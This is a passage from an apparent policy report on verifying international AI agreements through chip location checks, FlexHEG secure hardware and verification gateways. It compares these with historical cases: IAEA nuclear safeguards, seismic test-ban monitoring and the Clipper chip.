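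If the owner had misreported one record in every thousand, a check of 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record.

The gateway is especially suited to rivals because it contains no processor that both sides have to trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibers so that each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs, so neither can use the choice of numbers to send a hidden message.

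The biggest remaining leak is through the AI model's answers. Small differences in arithmetic can change an answer when someone reruns the model, so inspectors have to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this tolerance to hide about a tenth of a bit of data in each token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. In the worst case, a data center with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Some newer software makes a model's answers exactly repeatable, which could prevent most of this leakage. The design also assumes that the gateway is the data center's only connection to the outside, which inspectors would have to confirm by other means.

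So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built parts of such a system that run at full speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration device in a few months.

Researchers have already tested analog sensors on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, taken with equipment from Amodo Design. The recordings cover training, inference and unrelated work, including training hidden in periods declared as inference. Verifying an agreement would require catching this kind of cheating, but testing an instrumented chip is much easier than monitoring a data center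 whose owner controls the power supply.

### What location verification supplies

Delay-based location verification would supply some of what these designs need.

| An agreement needs | Location verification supplies | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of each chip's identity | Device keys and attestation | Assurance that no government or manufacturer has copied the keys |
| A list of all large stocks of chips | A registry of exported American chips, if Commerce creates one | Chips in the United States, Chinese-made chips and earlier exports |
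| Proof that declared chips stay in place | A maximum distance from each landmark server | Servers and results that both sides trust |
| Detection of undeclared chips | A warning when a registered chip stops replying | Any way to find chips that nobody registered |
| Knowledge of what chips compute | Nothing | Workload verification |
| Resistance to tampering by a state | Keys that are hard to extract | Enclosures or outside sensors that experts have tested against state-level attacks |
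| Protection of secrets | A check that reveals little besides location | A way to examine models and data confidentially |
| Reliable operation at scale | Experience with large numbers of chips | Experience with governments that are trying to cheat |

Device keys are the most widely useful of these parts, because signed workload reports, licenses, and communication between FlexHEG enclosures all need them. They may also work for Chinese-made chips, since Huawei has developed or announced confidential-computing features, which normally include attestation.

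A registry could be even more valuable than the timed replies. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, to make sure that nobody is secretly stockpiling them. Inspectors would need a list of chips to draw those samples from. An export registry would be a poor substitute for a worldwide one, but it would give officials practice at recording resales, repairs and failures, which a larger registry would also have to track.

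### Would export controls bring the hardware to maturity faster?

Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test tools for later agreements, and Petrie and colleagues sketch how this could work for FlexHEG. US export controls and demand for better security would lead companies to install early versions in commercial data centers. Using them would expose flaws, governments would start to require the equipment, and rivals would eventually review and adopt it. This argument assumes that laws and sales will pay for the engineering, that the resulting parts will be useful for an agreement, and that smugglers will reveal the flaws.

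Research aimed at treaties has been short of money. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in FlexHEG grants in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in general in 2025. Even if FlexHEG had received all of it, the total would have been only $6 million to $14 million. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a major development effort calls for $10 million to $100 million. According to the LessWrong post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, there were no active FlexHEG projects when it appeared, because such work costs a lot and may earn little. A chipmaker has a much stronger reason to pay for a working mechanism if it can't export chips without one.

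The objection is that companies will pay for the cheapest mechanism the law accepts. Under the 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, that could be a periodic audit, which needs no new hardware. The Act also no longer requires its study of stronger mechanisms to include workload verification. Export policy can also change before engineers finish the hardware. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues based part of their proposed path on the AI Diffusion Framework, a January 2025 export rule that set strict security requirements for some foreign data centers. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

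Money could also come from sources other than export law. Companies developed confidential computing mainly to protect their customers' data and models. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit, to run AI safety tests confidentially. Some of the parts an agreement needs would therefore mature without export controls, but a registry of chips or a network of landmark servers probably wouldn't.

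Whether technology developed for export controls can be reused in an international agreement depends on which design the agreement uses. Signed workload reports would build directly on the keys and attestation in today's chips, but the gateway and power sensors are meant to avoid relying on those chips. If rivals decide that they can never trust each other's chips, most of the engineering done for export controls will be of limited use to them.

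A system run by one vendor could also become hard to change. Once millions of chips respond to Nvidia's servers, data centers will build their procedures around them, and a rival government would be asking Nvidia to rebuild a working product. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer the power to approve a chip's basic software from the manufacturer to a chosen inspector by revoking the old cryptographic keys, but nobody can redesign the circuits of a chip already in use. Petrie and colleagues accept that a system that began as a commercial product would not be entirely trustworthy at first. They propose that the signatories share its design documents and take samples apart to check that they match the documents.

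This problem would be smaller if engineers planned for it before deployment, when changes are much easier to make. A vendor could publish the format of the timed challenge, let other parties run their own servers, and keep the location check separate from the rest of its monitoring software. A law concerned only with smuggling gives the vendor no reason to do any of this.

The premise about smugglers is partly right, because people who design a test tend to miss weaknesses that a motivated opponent will find. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Smugglers would attack these products for profit, and engineers could learn what to fix from each scheme that investigators uncovered. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case have already changed advice about inspections in this way.

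But smugglers attack whatever is easiest. If they can fool an auditor with a copied label or buy older chips without attestation, they have no reason to pay for extracting a key, so the key's security stays untested. A state could afford the laboratory needed to extract one, and the chip's designer might help. Successful evasion also tends to stay hidden, so a long period without known failures might only mean that nobody noticed the failures.

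Deliberate attacks by experts would better test whether the hardware can resist states. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition or trials by intelligence agencies, after pilot programs and before mass production. Export controls could provide the pilot programs, and governments would then have to pay for the attacks. The argument for export controls is therefore strongest for tracking identified chips and weakest for verifying workloads and resisting states.

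### Dates on the two paths

The first FlexHEG document, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), appeared in July 2024, three months after IAPS published its proposal for delay-based location verification. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) followed in August with a longer account. The two ideas are close enough in age to compare their progress.

| Milestone | Delay-based location verification | FlexHEG |
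|---|---|---|
| Detailed proposal | April 2024 | July to August 2024 |
| First prototype for AI chips | By July 2025 | November 2024 |
| First product | Nvidia's monitoring software, generally available in May 2026 | None |
| Use at scale | More than 100,000 chips monitored by November 2026; number with location checks unpublished | None |
| Next target | Possible US requirement by the end of 2027 | Large-scale deployment by 2027, set in April 2025 |

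FlexHEG had a prototype first, four months after the memo, compared with up to 15 months for location verification. But the FlexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe only measures an AI chip's power use from outside, while the full design controls all the data going in and out.

The two efforts then progressed at different rates. Within ten months of the H100 demonstration of delay-based checks, Nvidia had released its monitoring software to all owners of its data-center chips. The FlexHEG memo had predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if there was a consolidated research effort, but enough funding for one never came. This fits the view that sales and legal pressure matter most when a prototype is being turned into a product. It is weaker evidence about export controls in particular, because Nvidia's customers also wanted the software to find failing chips.

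Large-scale FlexHEG deployment by 2027 no longer looks achievable. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the system into all leading chip designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier AI development. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new hardware would replace the old sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

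Simpler equipment could arrive much sooner. Petrie and Aarne think engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure for AI chips within one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway could be demonstrated in hardware within months. Both estimates come from people who want the equipment built, and much more work would remain between a demonstration and installation in a working data center. Even so, a few well-funded projects aimed at treaties might produce usable results before Commerce required anything beyond the Chip Security Act's first mechanisms, since it could wait until the end of 2030 or later to do so.

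The dates can't show which path would be faster for the same task. Timing a signed reply is far easier than proving what thousands of chips have computed. Location verification also started with years of research on locating cloud data and with keys already in the chips. FlexHEG has never had a large customer or a legal requirement to support it, so its slow progress could be due to the difficulty of the design, a lack of money or both. A fairer comparison would follow one part that both paths need, such as a tamper-evident enclosure, as separate versions were developed for export licenses and for an agreement.

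## Three earlier cases of national monitoring tools and shared use

Rival governments have sometimes relied on monitoring that one of them started alone. In the 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over inspections that the United States had first imposed on buyers of its nuclear reactors. American military research on detecting nuclear explosions later contributed to a worldwide network under a test-ban treaty. But the Clipper chip, the encryption device that Nvidia cited in 2025 as a warning against backdoors, was used only in one company's telephones. These cases help test the claim that rivals can never share a tool that one of them first imposed, though nuclear fuel, earthquakes and phone calls differ from AI chips in important ways.

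### Nuclear safeguards

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed what became the Atoms for Peace program, which helped other countries develop civilian nuclear energy. A buyer could make bombs from American uranium, or from the plutonium that forms in a reactor. Governments use records and inspections, called safeguards, to detect this.

The first export agreements, in 1955, covered only research reactors and small amounts of uranium with little military value. From 1956, the United States also prepared to export power reactors and demanded much broader rights. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), a record of congressional hearings, American inspectors could go wherever they needed at any time to account for the material. The United States could also reject reactor designs that would be hard to inspect. These rights extended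 to any plutonium made with American equipment or fuel, and to whatever the buyer made from that plutonium.

The US embassy usually gave the host government about three weeks' notice of an inspection. The inspectors compared the country's records with American ones, counted fuel elements and checked serial numbers against shipping documents. They then scanned some of the elements with a portable detector for the gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235. The scan tested the fuel itself as well as its label, as an attestation check does with a server.

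American officials described these inspections as an interim measure, and the 1956 agreements already provided for talks on handing them over to an international agency. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no safeguards system until 1961, partly because the Soviet Union and India opposed one. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the agency's Board of Governors voted 17 to 6 in June 1958 to reject an Indian proposal, backed by the Soviet Union, to delay creating a safeguards division.

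In November 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom, the nuclear organization of six Western European countries, would inspect its own members. Fischer thinks the worst consequence was that the Soviet Union lost any view of West Germany's nuclear industry, the one it distrusted most. Moscow therefore had no incentive to help the IAEA build a good system.

### How the United States handed over its inspections

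The first transfer, on September 23, 1963, covered all the American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan, including two large reactors. A transfer worked as follows:

1. The United States and the buyer, which already had an agreement with each other, asked the IAEA to administer its safeguards.
2. All three negotiated a new agreement that specified what the agency would inspect.
3. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the agreement.
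4. The agency's inspectors applied its own rules, which were the same for every country.

The United States could keep supplying the fuel directly, but it gave up its direct access to inspection results. State Department official Charles Thomas told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the United States would not get the IAEA's full reports, even on American fuel. It would see only what the Board needed to know, though the Board would get the details if inspectors found a violation. Other members had insisted on confidentiality because they feared commercial espionage.

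Fischer writes that every buyer except Japan at first objected strenuously to the change. These buyers were used to the American inspectors and on good terms with them, while an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. Israel reportedly feared that unfriendly officials would embarrass it by proposing a series of inspectors it would have to refuse.

The United States overcame the resistance by using its position as a supplier, since many agreements were due to expire and the buyers still needed American fuel. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that the United States had granted only short extensions while it tried to persuade countries to accept IAEA safeguards. Israel received a nine-month extension in 1964, and the United States offered it ten years once it agreed to the transfer.

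By April 1965, 12 countries had signed transfer agreements. The IAEA attributes the growth of its safeguards in the mid-1960s to the US decision, so export leverage probably spread the international system faster than persuasion alone would have.

### The Soviet reversal and the American reactors

The Soviet Union dropped its opposition in June 1963, three months before the Japanese transfer. Its representative, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to large reactors and told a startled Board that his country had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. In 1965 the Board unanimously approved a clearer set of rules, which a working group with Eastern and Western members had drafted.

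Fischer, a longtime IAEA official, discusses three possible causes. US-Soviet relations had improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Moscow had helped China toward a nuclear weapon and then fallen out with it. But Fischer has no doubt that the main cause was the third, fear of West Germany's growing nuclear program. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards if West Germany did the same, which supports his view.

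The Soviet government changed its mind because it wanted information about a third country that an international agency could provide. The technical quality of the inspections was not among the causes. But the IAEA's earlier work had given it rules, inspectors and some experience, so it could expand quickly once Moscow stopped objecting. In June 1964 its safeguards agreements covered 36 reactors in 11 countries, and by June 1970 the Board had approved agreements covering 78 reactors in 32 countries.

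The United States also opened a few of its own civilian reactors to IAEA inspection, starting with four in 1962. It wanted to give inspectors practice and show other countries that inspections didn't threaten their sovereignty. In 1964 it added the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts, which could produce more than 100 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA inspected Yankee three times in the first eight months, twice without warning. A single inspector from Argentina made one of the unannounced visits.

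This was a real but small concession. By April 1965, no other country had followed the American example, and no IAEA inspector had worked behind the Iron Curtain. Representative William Bates of Massachusetts complained that he would like "a little quid pro quo".

Equal treatment was again an issue in negotiations for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on virtually all their nuclear material. According to *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006), verifying that these countries weren't making weapons was the biggest issue Soviet and American negotiators had not resolved by 1966. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage if American companies weren't inspected too.

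The United States responded by offering to accept IAEA safeguards at its civilian facilities. The resulting agreement took effect on December 9, 1980, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance and lets the United States withdraw facilities that take on such work. An AI agreement probably couldn't allow the same exception, because the data centers that matter most to national security are among those a rival would most want to check.

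The safeguards case therefore shows only that two rivals came to rely on one inspection system mainly for information about other countries. Joint use of location checks would require the United States and China to rely on results about each other. Nuclear material is also easier for an outsider to test than a chip, because inspectors can measure its radiation with their own instruments and don't need a secret key that the supplier installed.

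### Detecting nuclear tests

The superpowers wanted evidence about each other when they discussed a ban on nuclear tests. In July 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva to consider how to detect violations. Explosions in the air or the ocean were fairly easy to detect, but only seismic waves could reveal a well-contained underground test. The experts had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion named Rainier.

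Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe a dispute much like the one over who should control location checks. The first seismic wave from an explosion pushes the ground upward at every distant station, while the first wave from an earthquake pulls it downward at some of them. Soviet experts wanted to rely on existing earthquake stations. Western experts objected that a station's operator could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires, and they didn't want a possible violator to run the equipment meant to detect violations.

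The two sides also disagreed about the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts, and an American study called for about 650. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, which would have identified 90 percent of seismic events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. Suspicious events among the remaining 10 percent would have needed on-site inspections, and the sides never agreed on who could order them.

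Nobody built this network. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground, partly because governments thought seismic monitoring was inadequate. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

### Project Vela Uniform

The failure led both superpowers to spend more on seismology from about 1960. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led the US program, Project Vela Uniform, which followed the recommendations of an expert group called the Berkner Panel. *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification* credits the program with creating the technical basis for all US test-ban negotiations.

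Vela paid for a worldwide network of identical seismographs. Stations had previously used instruments with different sensitivities, so scientists had trouble comparing their records. The United States began giving the new equipment to foreign stations in 1961. It had installed 52 sets by 1962, and the network reached about 120 stations at its peak, according to *Seismograph diplomacy* (2020). *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network* gives a peak of about 115. It also explains that the instruments recorded surface waves from small events especially well, which helped scientists distinguish explosions from earthquakes.

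The United States presented the project to its hosts as basic science and did not fully disclose its surveillance purpose. The Eastern Bloc, China and France, whose tests the United States most wanted to monitor, declined to take part, even though the gift was useful to every seismologist.

Vela still did much to prepare for monitoring a future treaty. Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the capability Washington had wanted in 1963, even without the network discussed at the Geneva talks. A national program could solve much of the scientific problem, but it couldn't give other governments a reason to rely on American data.

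### A network that both sides designed

In 1973 two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional expert meetings would never produce a working system, and they wanted a permanent group with a political mandate. The disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22, 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) is a history of the group by one of its original members. The group's first chairman was Swedish and its scientific secretary was Norwegian. American, Soviet, and East and West German experts attended its early sessions, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

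The group first had to agree on what each country would report, and it chose two levels of data. For every seismic signal, a station would routinely send a few measurements, such as arrival time and strength. Anyone who found an event suspicious could then request the full recording. The group chose this system partly because of the technology of the time, since the first trials sent reports by telex, but it also meant countries didn't have to start by sharing everything.

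Three global tests followed:

| Test | What participants exchanged | Where analysts worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly short measurements | Experimental centers |
| 1991 | Measurements and full recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data from a prototype of the treaty network | One center in Arlington |

Natural earthquakes supplied most of the signals, so the experts could practice every day without waiting for a nuclear explosion. The final test involved more than 50 countries, and its center in Arlington trained visiting scientists from many of them. By early 2002 the center had transferred its software to the treaty organization in Vienna. American engineers had hosted and developed much of the prototype, but by then other countries had helped to design, operate and test it.

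The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Ringdal (1996), who was the group's scientific secretary, called seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection technologies, largely because of the group's work. The other three detect sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive material. The treaty is still not in force, but a commission in Vienna is already setting up the monitoring system, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. Countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996. The network has detected fewer than a dozen since then, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025).

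### The 1988 experiment

Joint design took decades, but the United States and the Soviet Union settled a dispute over nuclear tests much faster. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1987 neither country had ratified it because they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. That year, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva and planned an experiment to compare their methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

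The United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site, and teams from both countries measured both explosions. The first was in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second was in September near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), the purpose was to help the governments agree on verification measures for the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty.

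Each team brought its own equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that American military transport planes flew across thousands of miles of Soviet territory, and that the Soviets invited the American team to drill a measuring hole with its own rig. The Nevada test cost $25 million, an ordinary amount for a nuclear test. The center's *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that the comparison let the governments settle the verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

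A private project had already shown that such visits were possible. In April 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada* reported that the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences would jointly monitor conventional explosions of up to 15 tons of TNT.

The official experiment worked because each side could check the other's method against its own measurement of the same event. A similar trial for chips would be much cheaper. The United States and China could each choose a data center, let the other install landmark servers nearby, and compare the distance limits that the two countries' servers calculated for the same chips. This would test the timing measurements, but not whether someone had copied a chip's key.

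That exception is the main limit of the seismic comparison. A country can't stop stations abroad from recording the waves from a large explosion, but a chip's location can be verified only if its owner keeps it connected and its key is secure.

### The Clipper chip

The US government wanted the Clipper chip to protect telephone calls without preventing police wiretaps. In 1992 AT&T had announced a device that encrypted calls well enough to make eavesdropping impractical. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed Clipper as an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it. In return, it agreed to buy many of the devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

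Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains the design. He was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when the government announced the chip in April 1993. Each call had its own temporary key, which both telephones used to encrypt the conversation with a secret NSA method called Skipjack. Before the conversation began, the chip also had to send a 128-bit block of data known as the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF). It contained:

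- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the temporary key, which the chip had encrypted with its own permanent key (80 bits);
- a checksum, a short number for detecting changes to the data (16 bits).

Two government agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct every chip's permanent key. Police with a wiretap would use a key common to all the chips to decrypt the LEAF and read the chip's serial number. They would then ask both agencies for their halves, combine them, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. Dividing the keys protected users from a single dishonest agency, but both agencies belonged to the same government.

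### Blaze's flaw and the end of Clipper

The system worked for the police only if callers sent a genuine LEAF. The receiving chip was supposed to enforce this by refusing to decrypt a call without one. But it didn't have the other chip's permanent key, so it could check only the 16-bit checksum and couldn't verify that the encrypted temporary key inside the LEAF was real.

Sixteen bits allow just 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different values. A random LEAF therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and after *n* attempts the chance that at least one had passed was

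1 − (1 − 1/65,536)ⁿ.

The chance of a correct guess is about 63 percent after 65,536 attempts and 95 percent after 200,000. A computer could make the attempts automatically, using the chip to test each guess. The caller would then have strong encryption and a LEAF that was useless to the police. Blaze found this by experimenting with a related card that the NSA had given him, without knowing how the secret parts worked.

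The *New York Times* reported the discovery on its front page before Blaze formally published it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994). In June 1994, the National Institute of Standards and Technology responded to his draft, saying that the technology still met its basic design objective and was voluntary for private users (NIST, 1994). This was a weak defense because the people police most wanted to listen to were also the most likely to build a modified device.

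The flaw probably made Clipper fail sooner, but Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway. Companies could increasingly encrypt data with software at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required a special chip. Outsiders couldn't examine Skipjack, and the collection of keys would have been an attractive target for thieves. Foreign buyers had even less reason to want Clipper, because it would have let American agencies listen to their calls. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip.

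Export controls were the government's main source of pressure. US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a license to sell it abroad, and the government offered easier exports to those that used Clipper. The offer wasn't good enough, and the government tried several revised schemes. It published Skipjack in 1998, then relaxed the encryption rules at the end of the decade without getting the access it had wanted. The Chip Security Act's sponsors have made a similar offer by linking location checks to possible relief from chip controls.

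Nvidia's warning about Clipper applies less to timed location checks, because they don't expose the content of anyone's data, which Clipper could. Blaze's attack also wouldn't work against a properly designed check, because the landmark server verifies the chip's whole signature, and guessing a valid one would take far more attempts than any computer could make.

### Four points of comparison

| | Nuclear safeguards | Test-ban monitoring | Clipper | Chip location checks, December 2026 |
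|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the system? | The IAEA, after the transfers | An international commission, with national stations | The US government | Nvidia, with results available for BIS audits |
| Did the sponsor accept it too? | Only at selected civilian sites | Yes | It bought the phones but held the keys | No requirement for chips in the United States |
| Could others inspect the design? | Yes, member states debated and approved the rules | Yes, experts from both blocs designed it | No | Only in part |
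| Did buyers have alternatives? | Few at first | They could use their own stations | Many | Few for most buyers, more in China |

Three cases can't show which of these points matters most, because both systems that rivals came to share had international management and open rules, while Clipper had neither. They do show that rivals can come to share a system that one side created. In both successful cases, however, other governments helped write new rules before the rival relied on the results. Simply inviting the Soviet bloc to join an American seismograph network had failed.

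The first and third points are the easiest to improve for chips, because Nvidia could publish the rest of its location check and let other organizations run landmark servers. The transfer agreements offer a model for importers such as Malaysia. The United States could make license renewal conditional on checks by an international body instead of an American company. Some importers might resist, as some did in the 1960s, if they trusted the United States more than inspectors from unfamiliar countries. Unlike in 1963, no agency exists to take over the checks.

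Equal treatment would be harder. Four civilian reactors were enough to demonstrate inspections to countries that depended on American fuel, but China would learn very little about US computing power from inspecting a few American data centers. The 1988 experiment is a better precedent, because each side took measurements at the other's most sensitive kind of site.

The biggest difference between China and other buyers is probably that China has alternatives. Washington could press Israel to accept IAEA safeguards because Israel wanted American fuel. It has much less influence over China, whose government is already steering companies toward domestic chips. China might take an interest in location checks if it wanted to know what other countries were doing with their chips. The same concern about third countries led the Soviet Union to support safeguards.
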